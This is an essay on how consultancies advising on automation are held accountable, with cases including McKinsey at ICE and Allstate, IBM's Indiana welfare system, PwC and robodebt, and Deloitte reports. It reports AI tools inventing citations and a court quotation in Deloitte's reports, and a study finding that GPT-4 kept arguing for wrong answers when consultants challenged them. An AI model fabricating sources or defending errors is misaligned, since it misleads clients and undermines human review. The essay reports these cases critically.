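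ICE staff argued with the consultants over these proposals in what one former official called "heated meetings". The agency renegotiated its contracts with detention companies and saved $16 million, mostly by cutting guard staffing. But a former official said the new contracts left out the proposals that had troubled staff most. ICE also hired only a fraction of the 10,000 officers because it didn't get the money. ICE's staff and budget therefore seem to have limited the plans more than anyone at McKinsey did.

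### What objecting achieved

Lovely had few ways to object. He could speak up in a meeting, ask to leave the project or complain to an ombudsman who, under McKinsey's code of conduct, could act on a concern only in exceptional circumstances. When he raised his fears about whom ICE would hire, one partner took offence and said he had a cousin in the Border Patrol who was a good guy. Another partner, himself an immigrant, privately encouraged him to sabotage the project. McKinsey's spokesperson told Lovely that the obligation to dissent had long been one of the firm's core values. That can be true even if dissent rarely changes anything, because the obligation doesn't commit the firm to acting on the objections it hears.

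Lovely decided that if he left, someone with fewer qualms would replace him, so he stayed and pressed ICE to adopt the slowest possible hiring timetable. Meanwhile, the firm proposed hiring officers in a gymnasium in one day. He considered leaking information but thought nobody would notice one more scandal in the first weeks of the Trump administration.

McKinsey's values at the time covered how consultants treated clients and colleagues, not how their work affected anyone else, so harming other people did not break them. Green (2019), in *I Worked at McKinsey. Here's How the Firm Needs to Change*, recalls a partner at the firm's annual Values Day describing how he found the "courage" to tell a client to make cuts. Green is much friendlier to the firm than Lovely is. He liked his colleagues and thought the vast majority of the projects he saw did social or environmental good. But he agrees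 with Lovely that when the firm served ordinary clients in confidence, the client's interests prevailed. Because the two men disagree about so much else, their agreement on this is more convincing than either account alone. Under these values, a consultant could show courage by persuading a hesitant insurer to cut 60 posts, and had no obligation to speak up for the claims handlers.

McKinsey's staff appear to have had more success when they objected together. They seem to have first learned of the ICE contract from a New York Times report in June 2018, according to Quartz's *McKinsey & Co. will no longer work with ICE*, and many complained. Two weeks later the managing partner, Kevin Sneader, wrote that the work had ended. In a letter quoted in The Hill's *Consulting firm cuts ties with ICE*, he said the contract had "rightly raised" concerns but had never focused on developing or implementing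 immigration policy.

The protest may not have been what ended the work. Two former officials told ProPublica that ICE officials were already dissatisfied with the consultants, whose main supporters at the agency had left. A week after Sneader's announcement, McKinsey signed a $2 million contract with another immigration agency, Customs and Border Protection, and it later signed one worth up to $8.4 million.

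Other consultancies also kept working for ICE. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, hundreds of Deloitte employees signed a petition against their firm's ICE work in July 2018, and Deloitte then took on another $44 million of it. Lovely's reasoning about his own replacement applies to whole firms because ICE would still have had consultants if McKinsey had refused on principle.

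More than 1,100 people at McKinsey signed a later petition asking the firm to be more open about its work for fossil fuel companies, Forsythe says in Carnegie Council's *When McKinsey Comes to Town, with Walt Bogdanich & Michael Forsythe* (2023). Some worried about how much harm one adviser could do. Erik Edstrom, a former consultant, had tried to calculate how many extra megatons of carbon dioxide a single consultant could cause by making coal mines more productive. McKinsey's leaders refused to drop such clients, arguing that the firm had to work with polluters to help them change.

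Sneader introduced closer vetting of clients, and Lovely thinks some of the new rules would have made it easier for him to object to the ICE project. The senior partners kept the rules but voted Sneader out after one term, the first time they had done this to a managing partner since 1976. This suggests that dissent and bad publicity can change a firm's procedures, though its partners may resent it. The partners had little reason to fear losing clients or recruits. Sneader told the Financial Times in 2021 that McKinsey had lost very few clients and had just had its best recruiting year. The firm can attract 200,000 applicants a year and hire as few as 1% of them, so it can easily replace those who refuse a project.

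### *When McKinsey Comes to Town*

Bogdanich and Forsythe's *When McKinsey Comes to Town* (2022) is the broadest investigation of McKinsey. It draws on many interviews with current and former employees and on client and billing records, according to Publishers Weekly's review. That gives it a much wider base than one person's memoir, although readers can't check what anonymous sources said.

Bogdanich and Forsythe's *When McKinsey Comes to Town* first describes the cases of U.S. Steel and Disneyland, where it connects maintenance cuts to fatal accidents. U.S. Steel hired McKinsey in 2014. Two years later, electrician Jonathan Arrizola died of an electric shock at the company's plant in Gary, Indiana. A union official said that McKinsey's plans had led the company to move Arrizola to an area he knew less well, and that this "quite possibly" caused his death. McKinsey's pay depended partly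 on the steelmaker's financial performance. Investors alleged in a lawsuit that some orders for parts needed approval from a "control tower" that included McKinsey, but both companies said the consultants had no such authority.

Current Affairs quotes Bogdanich as saying that consultants at Disneyland noticed the lap bars on the rides never failed and asked why workers checked them every day. The workers answered that the bars never failed because of the daily checks. McKinsey says its work had nothing to do with the accidents at the park. David Koenig, who has written books about Disneyland, couldn't say whether the fault lay with McKinsey's advice or with how Disney carried it out.

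These cases don't prove that the consultants' advice killed anyone, but the exchange about the lap bars illustrates a mistake that is easy to make with AI. If the consultants had data only on bars that workers checked daily, the data couldn't show what would happen without the checks. Similarly, a model trained on claims that experienced handlers have already screened for fraud can make the screening look unnecessary.

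### Allstate and the software that priced injuries

The book's chapter on the insurer Allstate is the closest to today's AI projects. The retailer Sears sold off Allstate in the early 1990s, and the new managers wanted higher profits. Forsythe says McKinsey tried to turn the claims department into a profit centre by settling most claims quickly and fighting anyone who disputed an offer. Afterwards, payouts fell and profits rose sharply. The chapter's title includes the phrase "Winning Will Be a Zero-Sum Game", which fairly describes a settlement, since whatever the insurer saves comes out of the claimant's payout.

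In slides for Allstate, McKinsey proposed paying claimants without lawyers within 180 days, the "Good Hands" treatment, which it expected to deal with 90% of claims (Bartelme, 2012, *Insider tells how some insurance companies rig the system*). Other claimants would get "Boxing Gloves" and might wait three to five years for their money. Allstate fought in court to keep the slides secret, but in 2008 it put about 150,000 pages online, including the McKinsey documents (InsuranceNewsNet, *Insurers Manipulate Systems To Underpay Claims*).

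Allstate also used a program called Colossus to value injuries. An Australian insurer had developed it with a software company in the 1980s, when the insurer's adjusters varied by more than 80% in what they paid for similar injuries. Programmers studied how the best adjusters made decisions and turned their methods into as many as 700 questions and 600 injury codes. The program combined an adjuster's answers with past settlements and jury verdicts, then suggested a range of payments. In Australia, payments became more consistent and costs stopped rising. Adjusters were still needed, but Colossus took over much of the judgment their job had required, and those who used to discuss injuries with claimants in their homes now entered codes.

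Mark Romano, a former adjuster, became Allstate's leading expert on Colossus. He had used it at another insurer, CNA, and thought the payments there were fair. After Allstate bought part of CNA's business in 1999, he found that Allstate's settings would cut CNA's payments by 18% across most of South Carolina and by 57% around Charleston. He says Allstate set him a goal of saving $33 million over three years, and he met it.

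Allstate could "turn the knobs", as Romano put it, by lowering all the values at once, by leaving unusually high verdicts out of the data so that an injury seemed to be worth less, or by training adjusters to record injuries as milder than they were. Romano developed migraines and vertigo, and left. Allstate did not dispute his account of the savings, but said the software only made recommendations and that regulators had found no violations of state law in its methods.

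Rob Dietz, an adjuster at another insurer, Farmers, described something similar. He and his colleagues assessed fair payments for a sample of claims to set the program's benchmarks, then learned that the company would cut the benchmarks by 20%. Internal documents that emerged in lawsuits against insurers also support Romano. One manual said companies adjusted Colossus "based on the desired projected savings", and other documents advised staff to talk about "consistency" instead of savings.

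State regulators reached a milder conclusion after spending 8,500 hours examining Allstate's use of Colossus and interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. They found no institutional underpayment, but they did find that Allstate had adjusted the program inconsistently across the country. They fined it $10 million and ordered it to tell claimants when it had used Colossus. Romano says the regulators never contacted him, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*. The Consumer Federation of America said the regulators had apparently ignored evidence that Allstate had tried to reduce payments under McKinsey's guidance. Romano later joined the federation and co-wrote a report for it, so his criticism and the federation's are not independent of each other.

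A large cut in payments doesn't alone prove that Allstate underpaid, because CNA might have been too generous. The evidence against Allstate is stronger on its motives, because a company that starts with a savings target and adjusts the program to meet it isn't trying to find out what an injury is worth.

McKinsey's part in this is less certain. Its slides date from the early 1990s, and Romano, who never worked for McKinsey, adjusted the program years later. His account is good evidence of how Allstate used Colossus but weak evidence of what McKinsey recommended. Robert Hartwig of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, called it "bizarre" to suggest that the McKinsey documents had set the course for all home and car insurers.

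Suppose the insurer with 200 claims handlers pays out $200 million in claims a year. If its new model sets payments 2% lower than the handlers would have, the insurer saves $4 million, more than the $3.6 million it saves by cutting 60 posts. An outcome-based fee tied to the total cost of claims would reward the consultancy for both. The handlers are also the people most likely to notice if the model starts setting payments too low. Dietz noticed, quit and agreed to teach lawyers how Colossus worked, and Farmers sued to stop him but failed.

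### What executives said at Davos

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, attended the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2019. He reported, in a column reprinted by ZNetwork as *The Hidden Automation Agenda of the Davos Elite*, that executives worried publicly about displaced workers and discussed "human-centered A.I.," but in private, including at meetings with consulting and technology firms, described a race to automate their workforces with little regard for the workers.

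Two people whose firms sold automation said on the record that companies wanted to automate heavily. Mohit Joshi, the president of the technology and consulting firm Infosys, said clients used to aim for workforce cuts of 5% to 10% but were now asking, "Why can't we do it with 1 percent of the people we have?" Ben Pring of Cognizant, a similar firm, said executives who cared about profit wanted to automate as much as they could but faced a public backlash. Katy George, a senior partner at McKinsey, made the competitive argument that companies "will be disrupted if they don't" automate.

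Joshi and Pring heard clients' requests directly, but they also benefited if executives believed that competitors were about to run their companies with a hundredth of the staff. Roose bases his broader claim about private conversations on his own reporting, and he doesn't name the executives or say how many there were. Several declined to tell him how much they had saved by automating jobs.

The column is better evidence of what executives wanted than of what they later did. It recorded intentions that a survey of layoffs would have missed. Nearly eight years later, American unemployment is low, and most companies in McKinsey's 2026 survey reported little or no change in headcount because of AI. Managers who failed to automate in 2019 may have lacked the technology, and the models they can buy now are far more capable.

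Roose was also sceptical of promises to retrain people. Accenture claimed in 2017 that it had automated 17,000 back-office jobs without layoffs by training people for other work in the firm. But Accenture is only one employer, and a World Economic Forum report estimated that companies could profitably retrain only one in four of the 1.37 million workers it expected automation to displace fully over a decade.

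### Who talks, and about which clients

Former employees who speak out are not a random sample. Bogdanich and Forsythe contacted many current and former McKinsey staff through LinkedIn, but after their first articles appeared, disappointed consultants began to contact them. Forsythe says many were idealistic young people who felt that the firm's conduct didn't match what it had told recruits. Consultants who were content with their work have little reason to call a reporter. So although the book is good evidence that certain things happened, it can't reliably show how often they happen. Green's account partly corrects for this, but he worked at the firm for only two years and saw few of its thousands of projects.

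Lovely published his account six years after leaving ICE. He admits that some details rest on his memory alone, and that sleep deprivation and stress have blurred parts of his time at Rikers. His writing about McKinsey also launched his career as a journalist, which gives him a reason to tell a dramatic story. But much of what he reports makes him look bad, including his wish to beat up teenagers and his willingness to stay at ICE, and people who invent stories about a former employer usually make themselves look better.

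Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. McKinsey's consultants sign nondisclosure agreements, and the firm told them not to name clients even to their partners at home. Lovely first published anonymously because he was afraid of attacking such a powerful former employer. He says in Obsolete's *Has McKinsey Tried To Kill Me Yet?* that when a friend mentioned him to someone they knew at the firm, the person replied, "you know the rat!?" Colleagues who could show that his account is too harsh or too lenient face the same pressure to keep quiet.

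The known cases overrepresent governments and companies sued by their customers, because private companies that nobody sues rarely have to show outsiders anything. ProPublica could sue for ICE's records because ICE is a public agency, and lawyers forced Allstate to hand over its slides because injured customers had taken it to court. Even public records can be incomplete. At McKinsey's request, a few senior jail officials and consultants at Rikers used Wickr, a messaging app that automatically deletes messages.

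Despite these faults, insiders' accounts can explain how a decision came about. The kind of tax records that the Belgian study used would list Rikers as a client that paid McKinsey $27.5 million. They would not show that the consultants had set bail aside, that officials had handpicked the prisoners in the trial or that jail staff had tried to stop a payment. To learn the same things about an AI project, an outsider would want the first version of its scope, any headcount plans the managers rejected and the rules for choosing which cases went into the pilot. The project's consultants have usually seen all three, but they are usually bound by confidentiality agreements.

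## Who answers when the advice or the system fails?

Even when outsiders learn what went wrong on a project, it can be hard to say who should answer for it. Suppose the insurer installs its claims model and cuts 60 jobs, and a year later a regulator discovers that the model wrongly rejects one claim in twenty. The managers say they relied on specialists. The consultancy says the managers set the scope, approved the tests and accepted the system. The AI supplier says it told customers in its terms to check the model's output. All three statements can be true. The result is an accountability gap, in which each party can point to another and nobody answers for the harm.

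A customer whose claim the model rejected can still complain to the insurer or sue it. But neither the customer nor the handlers who lost their jobs have a contract with the consultancy or the supplier. Those firms normally answer only to their own clients, on terms that customers and handlers never see.

### What the contracts allow

A consultancy usually promises to work with reasonable skill and care, not to achieve a particular result. If the insurer gains $1 million a year instead of the $3 million in the business case, the shortfall alone is not a breach of contract. The insurer would have to show that a competent consultant would not have made the same forecast, and the consultancy could reply that the managers supplied the figures. Contracts also commonly give the client a fixed period to test a system or comment on a report, and a client that signs off and complains a year later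 has a weaker case.

Liability caps limit what the client can recover even if it wins. Suppose the wrong rejections cost the insurer $10 million in repayments, fines and temporary staff. If the contract caps the consultancy's liability at its $3.2 million fee for the diagnosis and installation, the insurer bears at least $6.8 million, however careless the consultants were. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as lost revenue from customers who leave after reading about the rejections. AI suppliers typically warn in their terms that a model's output may be wrong, and a consultancy that builds on the model can pass that warning on to its client.

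A large firm's structure also limits its liability. A letter from Deloitte (2025) to Australia's finance department carries a standard notice that the global organisation and each national firm are liable only for their own acts. A client of the Australian firm therefore can't ordinarily claim against the much larger worldwide organisation. According to the same notice, a scheme under professional standards law limits the Australian firm's liability. Such schemes let professionals cap the damages they pay, in return for carrying insurance and meeting professional standards.

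### IBM's welfare system in Indiana

Few disputes over these terms reach a public judgment, but one between Indiana and IBM did. The state hired IBM in December 2006 to automate and centralise its welfare system. The contract was to last ten years and cost $1.3 billion, according to the state supreme court's ruling in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (David, 2016). Applicants had previously met a caseworker at a county office. Under the new system, they applied online or through a call centre, and a central operation decided who qualified.

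The system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties. Applicants waited too long for decisions, and staff filed scanned documents in the wrong categories. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, passed on complaints that people had wrongly lost benefits, or had been refused them without proper notice of their right to appeal. Indiana ended the contract in October 2009, less than three years after signing it, and moved decisions back to local offices. In May 2010, the state and IBM sued each other on the same day.

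IBM could defend itself on several grounds. A recession had more than doubled unemployment, floods had disrupted the launch, and the state had expanded IBM's work eleven times. In October 2008 one official rated IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten, and two months later the governor said the new system was "far better than what preceded it". The contract listed accurate and timely decisions among its aims, but under its terms those aims could not expand IBM's obligations. IBM had also paid the agreed penalties for some of its delays, and the trial judge accepted those payments as a substitute for being on time.

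The trial judge ruled that IBM had not seriously breached the contract, but the supreme court disagreed. The contract had a procedure for requesting changes if the economy worsened and another for giving notice of a natural disaster, and IBM had used neither. Paying penalties did not remove the state's right to end the contract. IBM executives had also admitted that the state had reason to be dissatisfied. IBM's attempt to shift the blame failed largely because the contract specified how to measure performance and how to raise a problem. A consultant's advice is much harder to measure than the time it takes to process an application.

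The courts awarded Indiana $128 million in damages, the most its contract with IBM allowed ($125 million for direct losses and $3 million for indirect losses) and about a tenth of the contract's price. After they subtracted what Indiana owed IBM, mainly for equipment and for taking over its subcontracts, IBM had to pay $78.2 million (David, 2019, *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*). The judgment came almost ten years after Indiana ended the contract. The money went to the state, and the people who had wrongly lost benefits were not parties to the case.

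### PwC and the report that never arrived

IBM ran the system that failed, but PwC's role in Australia was closer to ordinary advice, because the firm reviewed a failing system that the government had built. From 2015 the government used an automated scheme, later known as robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and lived on benefits in the second half, the scheme assigned them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported none. The government demanded money back unless they could prove that figure wrong.

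Robodebt recovered more than A$750 million from over 380,000 people, according to a February report in The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019, and the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims the next year, according to a July report in The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

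The Department of Human Services hired PwC in February 2017, when the scheme was already attracting public criticism. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the fullest account of the project. PwC charged A$853,859 plus tax to review how the department ran the scheme and recommend improvements. At an official's request, the firm removed references to debt from its proposal. The agreed scope included the legal basis of the department's rules, but not whether averaging produced accurate debts. After one PwC consultant shared an article about a possible parliamentary inquiry, a colleague wrote, "It's critical that the scope of work is tight."

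Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary who supervised the work, sent back detailed changes to the slides PwC was preparing for the minister. Late one evening she asked the firm to add that putting the process online was still the right approach, if that was PwC's view, and a partner agreed 13 minutes later. Another partner, Shane West, soon asked how far PwC was "selling the message of Malisa in particular versus presenting our analysis and views".

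By the end of May, PwC had a 106-page report almost ready. In it, PwC called the policy's overall intent "sound" but said the department needed to redesign how it carried out the policy. PwC never delivered the finished report, but it billed the department for the second half of its fee, and the department paid. Neither has a written record of why PwC didn't deliver the report. When West gave evidence about this in 2023, the head of the Royal Commission, Catherine Holmes, said his account challenged credulity.

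The Royal Commission inferred that Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, had told PwC not to deliver the report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found it more likely that Golightly had given the instruction, without Campbell's involvement. It thought the department feared the report would leak or be obtained under freedom-of-information law. The later finding draws on more evidence, but it depends partly on Campbell's denial, and Golightly had died before either inquiry began.

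The two commissions also disagree about how much the missing report mattered. The Royal Commission considered it far more critical than the slides, while the anti-corruption commission found that the slides had given the minister the same essential facts. But outsiders were much less likely to see the slides than the report, because the slides were attached to a confidential Cabinet document. The report might not have stopped robodebt, since PwC had not examined the averaging. The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, had already finished investigating the scheme in April.

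PwC can say that the department set the scope and apparently declined the report, and the department can reply that PwC had promised a report and charged for it. But PwC's client was the department, not one of its deputy secretaries. The firm could have asked for the instruction in writing, or sent the report it had contracted to produce.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, none of them aimed at consultants. One was that departments record their reasons whenever they leave legal advice in draft. If the same rule had covered consultants' reports, investigators in two inquiries would not have had to guess who turned PwC's report down. The Royal Commission also referred six people, all officials or former ministers, to the anti-corruption commission. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct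 by misleading others about the scheme, but neither finding concerned PwC.

### Deloitte's false citations

Another Australian department hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system it uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. Deloitte's report, dated July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025). A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist. When the journalist's questions reached the department, its deputy secretary, Rishniw, demanded an explanation from Deloitte by the end of the day.

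In its letter to the finance department that September, Deloitte described two uses of AI. With the client's agreement, the consultants used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. Just before finishing, they also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case that had led to the end of robodebt, and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte did not cite the client's consent for this second use. One of the faulty citations credited an article to Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against robodebt's averaging as a tribunal member in 2017.

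Deloitte gave two different accounts of its checks. In September it said that trained staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with the firm's policies but missed some errors. In October its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the department in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The difference matters to other clients. Either staff followed the policies and the policies were inadequate for catching invented sources, or staff ignored them and the firm has to explain why nobody noticed before publication.

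Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the contract price, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens press release about a Senate hearing. The department confirmed to CFO Dive that it had received more than A$97,000. Nobody has shown that the errors led to a wrongful penalty, so the clearest loser is the taxpayer, who paid more than three-quarters of the price for a report that Deloitte had to correct. Finance officials told the hearing that they had learned of the errors from the media.

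The dispute in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador is over whether false citations undermine a report's conclusions. The province paid Deloitte C$1.6 million for a plan to address shortages of health workers and published it in May 2025. That November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported that the plan cited research papers that don't exist. Deloitte admitted the citations were wrong but stood by the plan, a health department spokesperson said in Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. The province asked the firm to review all 526 pages.

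Deloitte's defence is unconvincing because, according to Fortune (2025), the plan used made-up papers to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness. CTV News reports that one of them supposedly compared the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally and overseas. A recommendation can still be right when its source is invented, but Deloitte would need to show what other evidence supports it. In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the firm says it is "fully responsible" for the quality of its work. It is unclear what that responsibility will cost the firm. In 2026 the province told CFJC Today that it was still "reviewing options related to compensation".

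Shepherd, a public administration scholar, told Medicine Hat News (2025) that a civil servant who submitted such work would face a reprimand "at the very least". This is a fair complaint about how lightly governments treat consultants. But reporters also found false citations that year in an education plan by a team the province itself had set up, so the problem is not limited to consulting firms.

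### Why consultants miss errors

An experiment at BCG two years earlier had suggested that consultants would struggle to catch a model's mistakes. Researchers at Harvard and other universities gave 758 of the firm's consultants realistic tasks and randomly chose who could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023). On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher.

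The researchers designed another task on which GPT-4 would tend to give a plausible but wrong answer. Consultants had to decide which of a company's brands to invest in, and the right choice depended on details in interview notes as well as a spreadsheet. About 84% of those without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. A short training session on using the model did not help. Graders also rated GPT-4 users' written recommendations more highly, so a client would have had trouble spotting the wrong ones.

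Some of the same researchers later studied how GPT-4 responded when BCG consultants challenged its answers. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model often gave more arguments for its original answer instead of correcting it. Fabricated sources also appeared in products built for professionals. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools from two leading publishers and found that the tools gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

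These studies are now mainly of historical interest, since the models of late 2026 are far more accurate than GPT-4. But reviewers don't necessarily check better when there are fewer errors. A reviewer who has found 99 sound citations in a row may barely look at the hundredth. The studies also don't measure how many errors remain in the advice clients receive. In Australia and Canada, the errors came to light because the reports were public and people outside the government checked the sources, but nobody outside the insurer would read the footnotes to its headcount plan.

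### Who paid

| Case | Fee | Failure | Who was harmed | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM in Indiana | $1.3 billion over ten years, ended early | Late and wrong decisions on benefits | People who needed benefits, and the state | A court ordered IBM to pay the state $78.2 million |
| PwC in Australia | A$853,859 | A report the firm never delivered | Robodebt's victims, if the report would have helped them | The government compensated victims, after paying PwC in full |
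| Deloitte in Australia | About A$440,000 | False citations and an invented quotation | Taxpayers; no other victim known | Deloitte refunded A$97,587 |
| Deloitte in Newfoundland and Labrador | C$1.6 million | False citations, some behind cost estimates | Taxpayers; no other victim known | Province still considering compensation in 2026 |

When a firm paid, its contract meant that the money went to the client. A client who is satisfied, embarrassed or keen to avoid publicity can therefore choose not to pursue the firm. Robodebt did the most harm, and it was also the case where the adviser's part was hardest to establish. PwC did not invent or run the scheme, and even a perfect report might have changed nothing.

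### Rules that reach advisers

Some public rules apply whatever the contract says. In December 2022 the United States passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, after revelations that McKinsey had worked for both opioid makers and the agency that regulates them. The act gave the officials who write federal purchasing rules 18 months to define such conflicts more clearly, give examples and update what contractors must disclose, but they didn't publish a proposal until January 2025. The law covers firms that only advise, so the new rules could require McKinsey to disclose its stake in OpenAI's Deployment Company before telling a federal agency which AI to buy. But the law protects the government as a buyer, not private insurers or people who lose their jobs because of honest advice.

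Governments can also stop buying from a firm. In 2022, South Africa's treasury barred Bain & Company from public contracts for ten years over its advice on reorganising the national tax agency. In Australia, the finance department began reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). A ban can cost a firm far more than a refund, but it also punishes staff who had nothing to do with the failure, and a government that relies on a few large firms will hesitate to exclude one. Deloitte argued that its errors were not a "Significant Event", a term in its government contract that covers matters that could do material harm.

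The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties mainly on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it in their work. The strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public bodies use to decide on welfare benefits and those that employers use to hire, promote or dismiss people. Providers must test and document such a system and make human oversight possible. Deployers must monitor it, and employers must tell affected staff before using it at work. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for welfare and employment systems.

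An integrator can become a provider under the Act if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or changes it substantially. A consultant who only recommends a system is normally neither a provider nor a deployer. The insurer's model probably wouldn't count as high-risk if it only reads claims for car repairs, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't depend on how many jobs a system replaces. Even robodebt, which divided a year's income by 26, might have fallen outside the Act, because the Act excludes simple software that only follows rules written by people.

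| Rule | Does it reach a firm that installs AI? | Does it reach a firm that only advises? | What can the people harmed do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Yes, usually up to a cap | Yes, if the advice was careless or never arrived | Usually nothing, because the contract is with the client |
| US conflict-of-interest law | Yes, on federal contracts | Yes, on federal contracts | Complain to the agency, which decides what to do |
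| Procurement bans | Yes | Yes | Press the government to act |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it is a provider or deployer | Normally no | Complain to a regulator about the system |

The duty to consult staff before layoffs also falls on the employer, so a consulting firm that advises a private company on which jobs to automate, but doesn't install the systems, is accountable to almost nobody except that company.

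### The case against wider liability

Justice Slaughter, who dissented in part from the 2019 Indiana ruling, thought the court had charged IBM for a more expensive system than the one IBM had agreed to build. He warned that other suppliers might now refuse to work for Indiana, or charge more to cover risks they couldn't foresee.

The premium could be large. Suppose one in twenty projects like the insurer's ends with a loss of $20 million. If the contract caps the consultancy's liability at its $1.2 million fee for the diagnosis, the risk costs it an average of $60,000 per project. Without a cap, the average is $1 million, and the firm would have to nearly double its fee to cover it. Small consultancies might be unable to find an insurer and leave the market to the Big Four. The client's managers may also be better placed to prevent a loss, since they control the system after the consultants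 leave.

But most of that $1 million is money the insurer or its customers already lose when the model wrongly rejects claims. Liability moves part of that loss to the consultancy and gives it a reason to prevent it, though it also adds legal costs. IBM also signed a contract that exposed it to $128 million in damages, so large suppliers will accept substantial liability when the work is valuable enough.

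Fear of lawsuits could make advice more timid. A consultant might recommend whatever competitors are doing, because it is easy to defend in court, or avoid writing down doubts about a plan. Fear of exposure already seems to have kept PwC's report out of the department's files, even without a lawsuit. Whether timid advice would help workers depends on what the firm is liable for. A firm that has to pay for wrongly rejected claims may suggest a longer trial and keeping more of the experienced handlers to check the model, while one that has to pay for savings that don't arrive may press for deeper cuts.

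A narrower form of liability would avoid much of this. Firms could be liable for inventing evidence, hiding an interest in a supplier or withholding a report they had promised, but not for an honest forecast that turns out wrong. Avoiding those failures takes little work relative to the size of the contract. A junior consultant who spent ten minutes on each of 200 citations would finish in about 33 hours, on a contract worth A$440,000. Public clients could also require a full refund for invented evidence and publish every report they pay for, with exceptions for security and personal data. These terms would not help a claims handler who loses her job under a plan that was careful, honest and properly documented. She could still object to the plan, but not by claiming that the consultants had failed.

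## What do advisers and employers owe displaced workers?

A worker can lose half a year's pay even when the plan is careful and honest. A company close to bankruptcy may be unable to avoid this and may have little money to reduce the loss, so a profitable company is a better test of what employers and advisers owe.

The company from the fee example makes good profits and employs 1,000 support staff at $60,000 a year each. Suppose its managers ask a consultant to plan an AI system that will remove 400 of those jobs and save $24 million a year in wages. The consultant's team needs support staff to explain how they deal with difficult callers. The managers insist that the team tell the staff the project is about better service, and that nobody mention job cuts until the system works.

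### Harming people and wronging them

If the company has six million customers and passes on the whole saving, each pays $4 less a year. If it keeps the saving, its owners gain instead, and the 600 remaining staff may have safer jobs at a stronger company. Suppose each of the 400 displaced workers loses $30,000, mostly through time without work. Together they lose $12 million once, while others gain up to $24 million every year, before the cost of the system. Economists call such a change Kaldor–Hicks efficient because the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually do.

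The totals also don't show how unevenly the gains and losses are distributed. Few customers would notice saving $4, but losing $30,000 can force someone out of their home. One response is to count a dollar as worth more to a poorer person, which narrows the gap between total gains and losses and may reverse it. Another is to say that no number of tiny savings can justify a serious loss to one person, but that would rule out most new technology, including much that today's support staff rely on.

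A person can suffer a large loss without anyone having acted wrongly. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished setting back a person's interests from violating their rights. A café that opens next door to another can ruin its rival without wronging it. An employee who gives proper notice and resigns in the busiest week of the year harms her employer but breaks no obligation. If either side may end the contract, the company doesn't wrong its support staff merely by laying some of them off when it needs fewer.

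The comparison with a resignation is too favorable to the company, however, because a company that loses one support worker still has 999 others, while a worker who is laid off loses her only job. She may also have spent years learning products that no other employer sells. In this case, the staff's knowledge also goes into the system that replaces them. These facts give the 400 a good claim to decent terms but a weaker claim to keep their jobs, since a company that had to keep every job its staff had become good at could hardly adopt any new tool.

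The managers' condition is different because it involves deceiving the support staff. Those who believed the story about better service would help to remove their own jobs without a chance to bargain, object or look for other work. The deception would wrong even someone who left for a better job the following week and lost nothing.

### "The client decides"

The managers carry most of the responsibility for cutting the jobs, because they have the authority and make the decision, but it doesn't follow that the consultant carries none. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that people can be involved in others' wrongdoing in many ways, some worse than others. They distinguish contributors, who help with a wrong that someone else commits, from co-principals, who commit it together.

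An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, expresses a contributor's blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that the act was wrong. Badness is how wrong the main act was. Contribution covers how essential their help was, how close it was to the final act, whether anyone could have reversed it, and whether they made the plan or followed it. Shared purpose is how far they wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

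Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1 and the deception scores 0.5 for badness. A partner who knows about it and plans the interviews around it might score 1 for responsibility and 0.8 for contribution, which gives 0.4. A junior analyst who only suspects it and builds one spreadsheet might score 0.4 and 0.2, which gives 0.04. Neither wants to deceive anyone, so the second half of the formula adds nothing. The scores are invented, but because the factors are multiplied, an analyst who knew nothing bears no blame, however useful the spreadsheet was. If the company tells the truth and treats its staff fairly, there may be no wrong for the consultant to be complicit in.

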